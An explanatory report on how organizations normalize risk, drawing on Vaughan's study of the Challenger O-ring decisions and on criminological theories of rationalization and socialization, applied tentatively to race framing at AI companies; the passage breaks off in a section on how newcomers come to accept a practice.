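# Normalization of risk inside organizations and its application to AI companies

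## What does it mean for an organization to normalize a risk?

An organization normalizes a risk when its members come to treat a danger as an ordinary part of their work. Sociologists and management scholars study this process to explain a recurring pattern in accidents and business scandals, in which competent people who meant no harm together approved something an outsider would have refused. Often they reached that point through a series of small decisions, each of which looked reasonable compared with the one before.

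In May 2023, more than 350 executives and engineers signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, according to Ethics Unwrapped's *Ethical AI Moral Judgments Swamped by Competitive Forces*, an article from the University of Texas. All three companies kept developing AI. One possible explanation is that people inside them believe they are in a race they must not lose, and that this belief has made the danger feel ordinary. Whether this is right depends on several matters of fact and on what "normalize" means.

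### Calculation and drift

The sociologist Diane Vaughan (1998), in *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations*, describes the amoral-calculator model as the most widely accepted picture of corporate crime. In this model, somebody knows the danger, weighs it against the gain and goes ahead. In simplified form, a manager breaks a rule when B > p × F, where B is the gain from breaking it, F is the penalty and p is the chance of being penalized.

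A hypothetical warehouse cools its rooms with ammonia, a poisonous gas. A written rule requires everyone to leave the building when the leak alarm sounds, and the evacuations cost $40,000 a year. The manager knows the pipes are corroded. He estimates a $500,000 fine for ignoring the rule and a 5% chance of getting caught, for an expected cost of $25,000, so he tells the crew to work through the alarms. If the government doubles the fine, the expected cost rises to $50,000 and he starts evacuating the building again.

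Now suppose that nobody at the warehouse knows of any corrosion. The alarm sounds, everyone leaves, and a technician traces the fault to a bad sensor. After the third false alarm, the supervisors sensibly agree that the technician should check the sensor before anybody goes outside. Some months later, the crew routinely finishes the truck while he checks. New workers hear in their first week that the alarm in room 4 always goes off. The warehouse now keeps operating during alarms that could be real, though nobody ever decided that it should. Doubling the fine would probably do little here, because the workers don't think of the habit as an offence.

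The second version is what Vaughan calls the normalization of deviance, in which people repeat a departure from a safety standard without disaster until it becomes the accepted standard. She developed the idea by studying the 1986 launch of the space shuttle Challenger, where she found that managers accused of breaking NASA's rules had followed them.

There is less evidence for choosing between the two accounts than the popularity of the first suggests. Vaughan grants that some famous cases fit calculation well. Executives in a price-fixing scandal among makers of heavy electrical equipment admitted that they had known it was illegal. Ford's documents on the Pinto, a car whose design had already led to deaths, show that the company compared the price of a redesign with a money value for the deaths it would prevent. As evidence on the other side, she cites a 1989 review of seventeen cases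 of misconduct by public bodies, in which the reviewer found careful weighing of pros and cons in only two. Her larger objection is that researchers had mostly relied on what people said afterwards, or on surveys that told respondents outright that an act was a violation and what consequences they would face. People at work seldom have that information in front of them. She accepts that many decisions to break rules may fit the calculator model, and her own counter-example is a single case, though one with an unusually full archive.

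Both accounts can also be true of the same company. An executive may calculate that a risk is worth taking, while the engineers three levels below have got used to it.

Vaughan's term, "normalization of deviance," applies only where people depart from a standard. AI companies largely write their own standards, in published policies that the industry calls safety frameworks. These policies state which AI capabilities require which safeguards, and when the company would delay development or release. A company that can rewrite its standard may come to accept more danger without anyone departing from a rule. "Normalization of risk" covers that case as well, and "normalization of deviance" is best kept for Vaughan's narrower process.

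### Learning the reasons

In the warehouse, new workers learned that the alarm did not matter. Criminologists studied this kind of learning long before Vaughan. *White-Collar Criminality* (Sutherland, 1940) argued against the view that poverty and its attendant troubles cause crime, citing fraud, bribery and false accounting among respectable businessmen. Sutherland proposed instead that people learn to offend from those who already do, which he called differential association. In his theory, whether people offend depends largely on how often and how closely they deal with offenders compared with law-abiding people. He described young people who leave college "with some idealism", end up more or less by accident in a business where an illegal practice is customary, and learn it as they would any other custom.

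Sutherland also wrote that a businessman who wants to obey the law finds that his competitors drive him to adopt their methods. He presented the theory as a hypothesis and his examples of business crime as illustrations, so this report uses his work more for ideas than as proof.

In his later textbook, Sutherland added that offenders learn rationalizations (justifications that let people take part in a doubtful practice without seeing themselves as wrongdoers) along with the techniques for committing crimes, but he said little about what these rationalizations were. *Techniques of Neutralization* (Sykes and Matza, 1957) described the ones juvenile delinquents use. Sykes and Matza noted that many delinquents felt guilt when caught, admired honest people, and had firm rules about whom one may rob. They thought this was evidence against the prevailing theory that delinquents lived by a morality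 in which crime was right. Delinquents seemed to accept that crime was wrong and commit it anyway.

Sykes and Matza's proposed solution starts from the observation that norms have exceptions. The law, for example, excuses people who acted in self-defense or under compulsion. In their view, delinquents accept more excuses than a court would. They also argued that a rationalization, usually thought of as coming after an act, can come before it and make it possible by neutralizing the person's own disapproval.

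They described five techniques. The right-hand column below is invented, to show how a justification of each type might sound in an AI company.

| Technique | What it does | An invented AI-company version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Denial of responsibility | Blames forces outside the person's control | "The market sets the pace. We don't." |
| Denial of injury | Holds that nobody really got hurt | "We've shipped five models and nothing happened." |
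| Denial of the victim | Casts the victim as deserving it, or loses sight of a victim who is distant or abstract | "Who exactly is supposed to get hurt?" |
| Condemnation of the condemners | Turns attention to the critics' motives | "They've never had to build anything." |
| Appeal to higher loyalties | Puts another obligation above the norm | "Somebody careful has to get there first." |

The column was easy to fill in because the categories are broad enough to fit nearly any reason a person might give, including good ones. That is a reason for caution in using the table as evidence, and past research gives another. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026), which applies the theory to the behavior of AI models, cites a 2005 review of five decades of work on neutralization. The reviewers concluded that such justifications are common among offenders but that their causal role remains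 in dispute. It is much harder to show that people would not have acted without their reasons than to show that they had them.

It is also unclear whether theories about crime apply here, since most of what worries critics of AI companies is legal, and an employee who accepts a risky release is not embezzling. Pinto, Leana and Pil (2008), in *Corrupt Organizations or Organizations of Corrupt Individuals?*, distinguish wrongdoing that mainly benefits the individual from wrongdoing by a group to benefit the organization. They note that a company with strict controls against the first may do little to discourage the second. If the AI case resembles either, it is the second, but Pinto and colleagues call an organization corrupt only if the wrongdoing is illegal, and accepting a danger need not be illegal. Criminology can still help explain how people quiet a doubt they continue to have, but that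 explanation does not show that the doubt was correct.

### Three things a race can be

Race framing means describing AI development as a contest that a worse actor will win if one's own company slows down. Using the word "race" is not enough, because the framing also includes the conclusion that slowing down would make things worse. More than 1,000 technologists and researchers warned of an "out-of-control race" in an open letter of March 2023, but they meant it as an alarm.

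Suppose the warehouse supervisor says, "The depot across the road has no leak alarm. If we stop every time ours goes off, our customers will move there, and more people will be breathing the stuff."

That is a claim about a competitor, and somebody could cross the road and check it. The AI version combines three claims, any of which could be false: that a rival is close, that the rival would behave worse, and that a delay would hand it the lead. Commercial rivalry certainly exists. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a Harvard Law Review chapter, dates the race to build and profit from AI to the debut of ChatGPT in November 2022, after which Microsoft invested $10 billion in OpenAI within a few months. It is much harder to check whether a rival would behave worse or whether a delay would hand it the lead. Those claims can also become true because people believe them. *AI Alignment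 vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) makes this point about hypothetical companies that build computer emulations of whole brains and defend mistreating the emulations by pointing to rivals. If every company reasons this way, together they produce the competition that each of them fears.

The depot across the road also creates pressure, whatever the supervisor believes about its alarms, because customers can leave. Production pressure is pressure from schedules, budgets or rivals that makes delay costly. It can affect people who find talk of a race silly, and it can push someone toward a danger they see clearly. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes a game in which participants who trailed their opponent showed a stronger tendency to choose the unsafe option. Participants also adjusted to what the opponent had done before. The paper concludes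 that competition changes what a risk is worth to the person taking it, so unsafe choices need not come from underestimating the risk. The game was stylized, and the participants were not running an AI company.

Finally, the supervisor's remark may be a story that settles doubts. A worker asks whether they should really be loading during an alarm, hears about the depot, and stops asking. The story persuades largely through the replacement excuse, the idea that one's own restraint is pointless because someone else would do the same thing anyway. If Anyone Builds It's *Making Sense of the Death Race*, written by opponents of building superintelligent AI, describes a cynical version in which an engineer expects disaster but thinks his own work barely changes the odds, so he might as well enjoy the money. The same piece cautions that explanations this simple often get real psychology wrong. The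 engineer's reasoning is a critic's guess, so it can't replace asking engineers what they think.

All three can occur in a single sentence, so people arguing about the race often address different questions. A true statement can serve as an excuse, so showing that a rival exists does not show that the story is innocent. Sykes and Matza made the same separation when they set aside whether a delinquent's complaint about his upbringing was valid and asked what the complaint did for him. Someone who uses the race to end an argument may also be right that the race exists. One rough way to tell a belief that guides a decision from a story that only justifies it is to see what happens when the facts change. If a rival drops back or agrees to stop, someone who was relying on the claim should become more willing to wait, while someone who only needed the story will find another rival.

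### Five links

The hypothesis that race framing has normalized risk in AI companies consists of five linked claims, and it is easy to mistake evidence for one as support for the others.

1. Staff share the story. Chief executives' essays and interviews are poor evidence of this, since they show what leaders want the public, investors or governments to hear. Surveys, internal messages and accounts from current and former employees bear on it more directly.
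2. The story justifies risks that staff would otherwise refuse. An engineer may accept a risky release because she thinks the risk is small, because the work is absorbing, or because of her shares in the company, and mention the race only when someone asks. The dispute over whether neutralizations cause anything applies here in full.
3. The story enters rules and routines. Scholars call this institutionalization: a practice becomes part of an organization's structures until people no longer question it. A clause in a safety framework that relaxes a safeguard when a competitor moves ahead would be a visible trace, though a clause on paper may never have affected a decision.
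4. Newcomers adopt the story. This is socialization, the process by which new members learn a group's practices and justifications. The rival explanation is selection. People who already believe in the race may be the ones who apply, and then the company has taught them nothing.
5. The accepted level of risk rises as a result. Some earlier level has to be on record for comparison, and the race story has to have caused the change. A company that relaxes a safeguard after learning that the danger was smaller than it feared has not accepted more risk.

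If, for illustration, each of the five links has an 80% chance of holding given that the ones before it hold, the whole chain has about a one in three chance (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33), which is much lower than the chance for any single link. Even if a link in the middle fails, a real problem could remain. Competitive pressure, for example, could raise the accepted risk in a company where no one believes the story, and that problem would have a different cause and probably a different remedy.

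Applying any of this to AI companies is new. In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, a conceptual paper from September, Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026) describe their work as, to their knowledge, the first sustained application of Vaughan's line of research to the developers of the most advanced AI. The middle links of the chain draw more on the management scholars Blake Ashforth and Vikas Anand, whose 2003 model explains how corrupt practices become routine in companies. A brief search found no study that applies their model to AI developers, though one may exist.

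## How did NASA come to accept damage to the shuttle's seals?

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff on January 28, 1986, and all seven people aboard died. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident traced the loss to a joint in the right-hand booster rocket, where the rubber seals meant to hold in hot gas had failed. Engineers had been finding damage on such seals since the shuttle's second flight, in 1981. NASA knew about the damage and had formally accepted it more than once, and Diane Vaughan studied how that happened.

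### The joint

Each booster was a steel tube packed with solid fuel. A contractor, Morton Thiokol, built it in Utah and shipped it in segments to Florida, where workers stacked them. The rim of each upper segment slid into a U-shaped slot on the segment below. Two rubber O-rings, each a little over a quarter of an inch thick, ran around this "field joint" to close the gap, and putty shielded them from the hot gas produced by the burning fuel. At ignition, the gas was supposed to push the putty outward, compress the air behind it and force the first ring (the primary) into the gap. If the primary leaked, the secondary ring was supposed to seal the joint in the same way.

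In a 1977 test, Thiokol filled a case with water at about one and a half times the pressure of a firing motor. The designers had expected the joint to close under pressure, but it opened by up to 0.052 inches. A ring seals only while it presses against metal on both sides. If the metal moves away, the rubber has to spring back fast enough to follow it, and the secondary ring could lose contact altogether.

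Rubber springs back more slowly when it is cold. Thiokol measured this in 1985 by squeezing an O-ring between metal plates, then pulling the plates apart at about the speed of the real joint. At 100°F the ring kept contact. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had not regained contact after ten minutes, when the engineers ended the test. Thiokol estimated that the secondary ring could be relied on to seal only in the first 0.17 seconds after ignition.

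### From "unacceptable" to "acceptable"

Thiokol doubted that the 1977 result would cause serious trouble. Engineers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama, which managed the boosters, disagreed. In October 1977, one of them, Leon Ray, reported that leaving the design unchanged was unacceptable. He then drafted memos for his branch chief to sign in January 1978 and January 1979. The second called Thiokol's position "completely unacceptable," and the Commission found no reply to it.

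In 1980, a review committee asked NASA to fire full-scale motors at temperatures from 40°F to 90°F and to run a burst test with one ring removed. NASA's booster program said its existing tests were enough. That November, NASA classed the joint as Criticality 1R, meaning that its failure could destroy the shuttle but it had a backup, the secondary ring. Yet NASA wrote in the same entry that nobody knew whether the secondary ring would seal once the pressure passed about 40% of its maximum.

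Marshall dropped the "R" in December 1982, after more tests. Since NASA's rules required a backup, the shuttle program now needed a waiver, and a headquarters official signed one in March 1983, about a week before the next launch. Although the official classification was now stricter, managers still expected the secondary ring to work. Glynn Lunney, who managed the shuttle program at the time, testified that he had assumed there would be two good seals unless a joint happened to have an unlucky combination of dimensions.

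Meanwhile, the boosters were coming back with damage.

| Flight | What inspectors found | Grounds for flying again |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Second flight, November 1981 | 0.053 inches of erosion on a primary ring | Reviewers of the next flight did not consider it |
| 41-B, February 1984 | Erosion on two primary rings | Thiokol calculated a maximum of 0.090 inches, and a ring with 0.095 inches missing had sealed in the laboratory |
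| 51-C, January 1985, with the joints at 53°F | Soot past primary rings and, for the first time, heat damage to a secondary | Exposure to hot gas was brief, and there was a second ring |
| 51-B, April 1985 | A primary ring in the nozzle joint that had lost 0.171 inches and never sealed, with 0.032 inches gone from the secondary | Engineers blamed a weak leak test, and NASA adopted a stronger one |

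The margin in the second row is about 5%. Later tests showed that a ring could lose 0.125 inches and still seal. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at Marshall, compared that with the worst erosion seen in a field joint, 0.053 inches, and described a margin of about two and a half times. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Commission, rejected this way of calculating a margin. The designers had expected no erosion at all, so a partly burned ring showed that the joint didn't work as intended, however much rubber remained.

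The third row relies on a backup that NASA had officially stopped counting on more than two years earlier.

The fourth row shows how a sensible fix can make damage more common. Before each flight, workers blew air into the joints to check for leaks. At low pressure, the putty could hide a bad ring, so NASA raised the pressure. But the air also blew holes through the putty, and these holes later focused hot gas on the rings. For the nozzle joint, the share of flights with ring damage rose from 12% to 56% when the test pressure went from 50 to 100 pounds per square inch, and to 88% at 200. Mulloy and Thiokol's Brian Russell testified that they understood the connection. They were choosing between a test that could miss a bad seal and one that made erosion more likely. Either choice was defensible, but by late 1985 a flight without damage was unusual.

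The last row did alarm people, because Thiokol's latest model had predicted at most 0.070 inches of erosion. Mulloy placed a launch constraint on the shuttle, a formal hold that somebody must address before each flight, and then waived it six times in a row. In December 1985, Thiokol asked Marshall to close the problem in its tracking system, although engineers were still working on a fix. When the Commission asked why, Russell said he had been asked to. Staff at Marshall marked the problem closed on January 23, 1986, five days before Challenger launched. Mulloy later called the closure an error.

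### Five steps, repeated

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (2015), the enlarged edition of a book from 1996, Vaughan describes the years before the accident as an "incremental descent into poor judgment." She found the same five steps each time, and flight 41-B is a good example:

1. A signal of danger appears. Inspectors found two eroded rings.
2. Officials acknowledge it. Thiokol filed a problem report, and Marshall began tracking the erosion.
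3. Engineers review the evidence. They compared the calculated maximum of 0.090 inches with the ring that had sealed with 0.095 inches missing.
4. Officials accept the risk. At the top-level review in March 1984, they approved the next flight while accepting that some erosion was possible.
5. The shuttle flies. It came back safely in April, with another eroded ring.

The fifth step supplied evidence for the next review. Mulloy told the Commission that reviewers asked whether the latest damage was within their "experience base." Every accepted flight enlarged that base, so damage that was new in February could be familiar by summer. NASA's tracking system had the same bias, because staff carried forward only problems outside the experience of earlier flights.

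NASA had understandable reasons for using the last accepted result as the standard. That result was the most recent information, it came from real flights, and responsible people had approved it. Going back to the original standard would also have meant reopening every approval since.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a limit starts at 10 units and reviewers relax it by 20% at each of ten reviews. The limit rises to 12, then 14.4, then 17.3, and after the tenth review it is about 62, or 6.2 times the original (1.2¹⁰ ≈ 6.2). No reviewer approved more than a 20% change, and nobody was responsible for comparing the latest limit with the original, which would have shown the full increase.

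The shuttle's limits did not loosen this smoothly. Thiokol's predicted maximum fell in 1985, from 0.090 inches to 0.070. Mostly, the range of damage that people were willing to explain grew, from none to erosion of the primary ring, then to soot getting past it, and then to erosion of the secondary ring. The arithmetic shows why small steps are hard to notice, but it poorly describes how the engineers reasoned.

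The cycle also looks a lot like ordinary learning. Some first guesses at a limit are too strict, and engineers who never relaxed one would be ignoring their test results. Reviewers may be unable to tell a good revision from a bad one within a single review. To see the difference, someone has to keep the original standard for comparison and ask what has been learned since then that justifies departing from it.

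### What Vaughan found in the archives

According to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, Vaughan was looking for an organization that had broken rules and expected to find amoral calculators. The Commission's report seemed to describe such an organization. Then, at the National Archives, she read an exchange between a commissioner and a NASA manager and concluded that the commissioner had not understood the manager's language.

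At NASA, a waiver was a formal procedure with its own documents and signatures. Members of the Commission took waiving a requirement to mean recklessly ignoring it, according to *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*, an article by the aviation-safety consultancy Aerossurance. Vaughan had decided to call the case misconduct only if she found rule violations, so she closely studied the three most controversial apparent violations. She found that all three complied with NASA's rules. Her sources included 122,000 pages of NASA documents, 160 interviews conducted for the Commission and her own interviews.

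This is strong evidence that managers did not break the rules, but weaker evidence that they did not knowingly gamble, because a manager can do that while following every rule. Feynman compared the decisions to Russian roulette, in which each survival makes the player more willing to pull the trigger again. Vaughan replied that nobody was gambling, because engineering analysis and safe returns had convinced managers and engineers alike that the shuttle was safe to fly. Roger Boisjoly, an engineer and critic inside Thiokol, gave some evidence of what his colleagues believed in a memo of July 1985, which warned that a failure could kill the crew. He described the position until then as flying "without fear of failure", and called it a mistake. If he was right about his colleagues, they had underestimated the danger rather than gambled with it. According to *Power to Explore*, NASA's history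 of the Marshall center, the Commission concluded that managers there and at Thiokol had known, or should have known, that the joints were hazardous. Vaughan's account is consistent with the view that they should have known, but it is much harder to reconcile with the view that they did know.

Vaughan explains the false confidence by three things working together, none of which she considers sufficient alone.

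One is the culture of the work group, the shared beliefs that the booster engineers and managers built up by handling the problem together. What looks like a row of warnings in hindsight was a mix of signals to insiders, because clean flights came between the damaged ones. Other signals were weak. When the cold flight of January 1985 returned with blackened grease between its rings, Thiokol noted that the temperature change had been the worst in Florida's history, so a repeat looked unlikely. Later that year, the signals became routine.

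Another factor was production pressure, which goes back to the contract itself. In 1973, NASA's evaluators rated Thiokol last of four bidders on design and development, but it won because it was substantially cheaper. Two officials later said the 1983 waiver was approved so that the next flight could go, though the man who signed it denied any connection. In Vaughan's account, people at NASA did not see such trade-offs as violations, because balancing cost, schedule and safety was their normal job. This is where she differs most from the usual account, in which people under pressure knowingly give up safety.

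The third is structural secrecy, her term for how division of labor and reporting lines keep safety information from decision-makers without anyone hiding it. NASA certified each flight at four levels, from the contractors up to headquarters. After the cold flight of January 1985, Marshall's managers received an 18-page analysis that listed low temperature as a concern. At the top level, the analysis had been reduced to a single chart that did not mention temperature. Marshall's staff also did not classify erosion as an anomaly, so it never entered the system that would have sent the program manager a report of each instance.

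Some people at NASA may have hidden what they knew about the damage. The Commission was troubled that Marshall's managers tended to contain serious problems and try to resolve them internally. Someone also has to shorten an 18-page analysis for a busy executive, and that person chooses what to leave out.

### The night before the launch

On January 27, forecasters predicted about 26°F for the planned launch time the next morning. The coldest joints on any earlier flight had been 53°F. Thiokol's engineers were worried and asked for a telephone conference, and 34 people in Utah, Alabama and Florida took part that evening.

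Boisjoly explained that a cold O-ring would be slower to seal. He later compared it to pushing a brick into a crack instead of a sponge. When asked to quantify his concern, he said he couldn't. Someone pointed out that soot had also got past a ring on a flight at 75°F. Boisjoly answered that he had inspected the hardware from both flights and that the damage from the cold one was much worse. Thiokol's vice president of engineering, Robert Lund, then presented the company's recommendation not to launch with the O-rings below 53°F.

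NASA's managers objected. George Hardy, a senior engineer at Marshall, said he was appalled but would not recommend launching against the contractor's advice. Mulloy argued that Thiokol was proposing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, after 24 successful flights without it. Under such a rule, he said, they might have to wait until April. Thiokol asked for five minutes to confer and took about thirty. Boisjoly and a colleague, Arnold Thompson, kept arguing until they saw that nobody was listening. A senior Thiokol executive then told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers made the decision, and Thiokol returned to the call and recommended launching. Nobody spoke when Marshall's Stanley Reinartz asked whether anyone disagreed.

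Normally, a contractor had to convince NASA that its hardware was ready. Boisjoly testified that on this night the engineers had to prove "beyond a shadow of a doubt" that launching was unsafe. Lund said that Thiokol had always had to defend its readiness, and that he realized only days later that the roles had switched. Nobody could prove whether the seals would fail or hold at 30°F, so whichever side had the burden of proof was going to lose.

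NASA's managers noticed a weakness in the 53°F limit. It was the temperature of the coldest earlier flight, which also had the worst soot, and Thiokol had reviewed that damage a year before and found it acceptable. Some of the charts Thiokol's engineers now used had earlier supported decisions to fly. By trying to stay within past experience, the engineers were also using the last accepted result as their standard. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative in Florida, also opposed the launch. He told the Commission that he could see why NASA questioned 53°F, but not why it would accept a recommendation to fly below 40°F, which he understood to be the lowest temperature at which anyone had claimed the motor was qualified.

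The flight history contained a better argument. That night, the participants looked only at the flights with damaged field joints, which had occurred at temperatures from 53°F to 75°F with no obvious pattern. When the undamaged flights are included, three of the twenty flights at 66°F or warmer had damage, compared with all four at 63°F or colder. If temperature made no difference, the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones only about 0.3% of the time. Leak testing complicates this slightly, because all four cold flights came after NASA had raised the test pressure on the field joints. Among the fifteen flights from then on, all four cold flights had damage, compared with two of the eleven warmer ones, which would happen by chance about 1% of the time. The 1985 rubber tests had already given a physical reason to expect this pattern, so it is less likely to be one of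 the coincidences people usually find when they search for patterns after an accident. It is unclear how much of the data anyone had assembled in one place before the launch.

The people with the final say never heard about the argument over the seals. Reinartz decided not to take it to the program manager, Arnold Aldrich, although his own deputy had recommended it. Mulloy spoke to Aldrich late that night about the ships that would recover the boosters but did not mention the seals. He still maintained afterwards that the seals were a matter for his level and that his level had resolved it. The launch director testified that he would not have launched if he had known of the 53°F recommendation.

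### How much do 24 safe flights prove?

If every flight has the same chance p of ending in disaster, the chance of 24 safe flights in a row is (1 − p)²⁴. That is 79% if p is 1% and 29% if p is 5%, so a run like NASA's would not be surprising even if one flight in twenty ended in disaster.

Statisticians often ask for the largest p that would still produce such a run at least 5% of the time. Setting (1 − p)²⁴ = 0.05 gives

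p = 1 − 0.05^(1/24) ≈ 0.117,

or about 12%. In other words, 24 flights without a loss could not rule out a danger of roughly one in nine. To push the bound down to 1%, NASA would have needed about 300 safe flights. Feynman found that managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000, while working engineers were closer to 1 in 100. No possible flight record could have justified the managers' figure, so they must have got it from somewhere else. The shuttle program eventually ended with two losses in 135 flights, and at that rate a run of 24 safe flights has about a 70% chance.

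The calculation also assumes that the flights are alike. Challenger's joints were at about 31°F, 22 degrees colder than on any earlier flight, so the earlier successes were very little evidence that this one would be safe. Seven of those flights had also come back with damaged field joints, but they count as successes if only lost shuttles count as failures.

Laboratory evidence suggests that people tend to count near misses as successes. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008), Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley had participants judge the manager of a fictional space mission, who made the same decisions whether the mission succeeded, failed, or was saved only by luck. Participants rated the lucky manager much as they rated the successful one, and well above the one who failed. In another experiment, participants decided whether to drive a Mars rover through dangerous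 weather. Those who heard that the rover had come through similar weather unharmed were more willing to drive, even though everyone had been told the odds of damage. In work published in 2012 with Matthew Cronin, Dillon and Tinsley found that the way a near miss is described also matters. People who saw an earlier hurricane as a disaster that did not happen became less inclined to protect themselves, while those who saw it as a disaster that almost happened did not relax in the same way.

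Participants in the rover experiment already knew the odds, so past luck gave them no new information. NASA's engineers did not know the odds of a shuttle failure, and it was reasonable for them to learn something from each safe return. The experiments show that people can take too much comfort from luck, but they don't show how much of NASA's confidence was excessive. The participants' decisions also put nobody's life at risk.

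Researchers have since applied Vaughan's idea well beyond NASA, and Sedlar and colleagues (2023) reviewed 33 studies that use it in high-risk industries. Their review is qualitative, so it is better evidence of how widely researchers have found the idea useful than of how often normalization leads to an accident. Researchers who start from accidents also risk repeating the teleconference's mistake of looking only at cases with damage. They can miss organizations that relaxed a limit and turned out to be right, because those seldom attract an inquiry.

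### Did the engineers know better?

Charles Perrow, a sociologist who studied accidents in complex systems, thought Vaughan had mistaken an exercise of power for an effect of culture. In the 1999 edition of *Normal Accidents*, he argued that engineers had warned of the danger and that managers had used their authority to overrule them. On this view, the engineers who understood the joint best had not normalized the risk.

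The teleconference fits Perrow's reading well, because Thiokol's decision to recommend launching is hard to describe as a shared belief. Boisjoly testified that no engineer spoke in favor of launching, before or after the private discussion, and that nobody asked him to help with the final recommendation. The Commission concluded that Thiokol's management reversed its position at Marshall's urging, against the views of its engineers, to accommodate a major customer.

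Vaughan replies by pointing to the years before the engineers objected, when engineers as well as managers produced the analyses that made erosion acceptable and signed recommendations to fly for flight after flight. When the engineers finally objected, they did so under rules they shared, which gave an observation about the color of grease less weight than a number. Boisjoly testified that he had been comfortable flying under normal conditions, meaning those within past experience. He also said that he would never take away management's right to hear an engineer and then decide. Perrow could answer that effective power produces this kind of deference to managers.

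I think the two accounts mostly explain different parts of the story. Perrow's better explains the half hour in which Thiokol changed its recommendation. It explains 1984 less well, when Thiokol's own specialists gave the reasons for accepting erosion and no executive had to overrule them.

Not everyone accepted the damage, however. Ray had opposed the design since 1977. In October 1985, Robert Ebeling, a Thiokol manager on the team trying to fix the seals, opened a report with the word "HELP!" and complained that others in the company were delaying the work. He later came to believe that Thiokol should ship no more motors until it had solved the problem. He told the Commission that he had voiced his opinion about the motors, but "not to the right people." NASA could accept the damage without persuading the objectors because it did so through reviews and signatures that did not require everyone's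 agreement.

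## How does a justification become routine in a company?

In Vaughan's account, most people at NASA believed that the shuttle was safe to fly, so they had no guilt to overcome. In many company scandals, by contrast, people suspect from the start that a practice is wrong but take part anyway, and years later the company is still doing it with a mostly new staff. *The Normalization of Corruption in Organizations* (Ashforth and Anand, 2003) explains this with three processes. Institutionalization makes the practice part of the company's routines, rationalization supplies reasons for it, and socialization leads newcomers to accept the practice and the reasons.

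### From one decision to a routine

Ashforth and Anand divide institutionalization into three phases: someone makes a first decision, the organization builds it into its structures and processes, and it becomes routine. *Business As Usual*, an article from the University of Arkansas, where Anand worked, illustrates these phases with a large pharmacy company that billed Medicare, the American public health insurer for older people. Medicare wrongly rejected about 10% of the company's claims and didn't correct the errors, so a pharmacy official decided to submit every tenth claim twice. The instruction became part of the billing process and outlasted the official, and eventually a data-entry clerk was duplicating every tenth claim without knowing why.

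The official's reasoning was better than it looks. If Medicare pays 90% of claims of equal size and the pharmacy submits 110 for every 100 it is owed, the pharmacy collects 1.1 × 0.9 = 0.99, or 99% of what it is due. But if Medicare later cuts its error rate from 10% to 2%, the same routine collects 1.1 × 0.98 ≈ 1.08, or 8% too much. Nobody would notice, because the clerk knows the instruction but not the error rate that once justified it.

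*An Examination on Rationalization in Fraud Triangle Theory and Normalization of Corruption* (Taniguchi and Asai, 2024), a Japanese review of the theory, describes a first phase in which someone with authority usually does something questionable or lets it pass. If it works and nobody gets caught, it becomes a precedent, and people hesitate less the second time. Managers then adjust workflows, targets and evaluations to fit. For example, the warehouse manager might start scheduling trucks on the assumption that nobody stops for the leak alarm. A worker who evacuates would then make a truck late, and her supervisor would see the delay as a performance problem.

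Taniguchi and Asai use the metal manufacturer Kobe Steel as an example. From at least the 1970s, staff at 12 of 66 Japanese sites falsified inspection results for products that did not meet customers' specifications. Staff called this *tokusai*, the name of a legitimate procedure in which a manufacturer ships an out-of-specification product with the customer's consent, but they did not get that consent. Employees passed the practice on to their successors for decades, and some had trouble recognizing it as misconduct.

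NASA's waivers also made exceptions routine, but they were signed and gave written reasons that an outsider could later read, whereas Kobe Steel gave its customers false data.

### Eight justifications

Ashforth and Anand extended Sykes and Matza's list of techniques from five to eight. The wording in the right-hand column is a paraphrase.

| Type | What the person tells himself or herself |
| --- | --- |
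| Legality | "The law doesn't forbid this, or doesn't cover it." |
| Denial of responsibility | "My boss decided. The whole industry does it." |
| Denial of injury | "Nobody lost enough to notice." |
| Denial of the victim | "They deserved it, or they agreed to it." |
| Social weighting | "Others do far worse, and the rule makes no sense anyway." |
| Appeal to higher loyalties | "I did it for the company." |
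| Metaphor of the ledger | "After all I've done here, I've earned this." |
| Refocusing attention | "I'd rather think about the rest of my job." |

The last one is weak on its own, and people usually combine it with another. Taniguchi and Asai propose a ninth, treating the act as a special case outside the rule. They consider it especially dangerous in organizations because an exception, once explained, can become the rule, as it did at Kobe Steel.

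Two justifications, appeal to legality and denial of injury, seem to fit AI companies well. People tend to appeal to legality in young industries that the law has not caught up with, and in jobs where the technology changes quickly. They deny injury more easily when the victims are far away in space or time. But the same conditions make these justifications more likely to be true. Much of what a company does in a new industry really is legal, and a future harm may never occur.

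The replacement excuse, which is not on the list, combines denial of responsibility ("it would happen anyway") with social weighting ("and they would do it worse").

In the model, a justification's effect depends on whether the group accepts it, even if it sounds weak to outsiders. An employee who invents an excuse alone has to defend it against his own doubts, but the excuse starts to sound like a fact about the business once several colleagues repeat it.

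### How newcomers come round

A practice can outlast the people who started it if newcomers learn to accept it. Ashforth and Anand argue that newcomers join what sociologists call a social cocoon, a close group whose members hear mostly from one another. Veterans carry out the practice calmly and befriend the newcomers. They explain the confusing parts of the job and suggest that any misgivings come from inexperience. They praise newcomers for taking part and criticize them for hesitating. Many groups that do nothing wrong train people in much the same way. A new surgeon, for example, has to learn that some of her discomfort comes from inexperience.

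Within the cocoon, the model describes three routes into the practice, and a new worker at the warehouse could take any of them.

In co-optation, rewards shift people's attitudes. The crew gets a bonus when trucks leave on time. The new worker likes the bonus, and over a few months she is increasingly convinced by the argument that the alarm is always wrong. She would be offended by the suggestion that the bonus influenced her.

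Incrementalism makes a risk routine through small steps. For example, in her first week, a warehouse worker carries one last box to the truck while an alarm sounds. A month later she finishes loading the pallet, and by summer she works through the whole alarm. At each later step, refusing would mean admitting that the previous step was a mistake.

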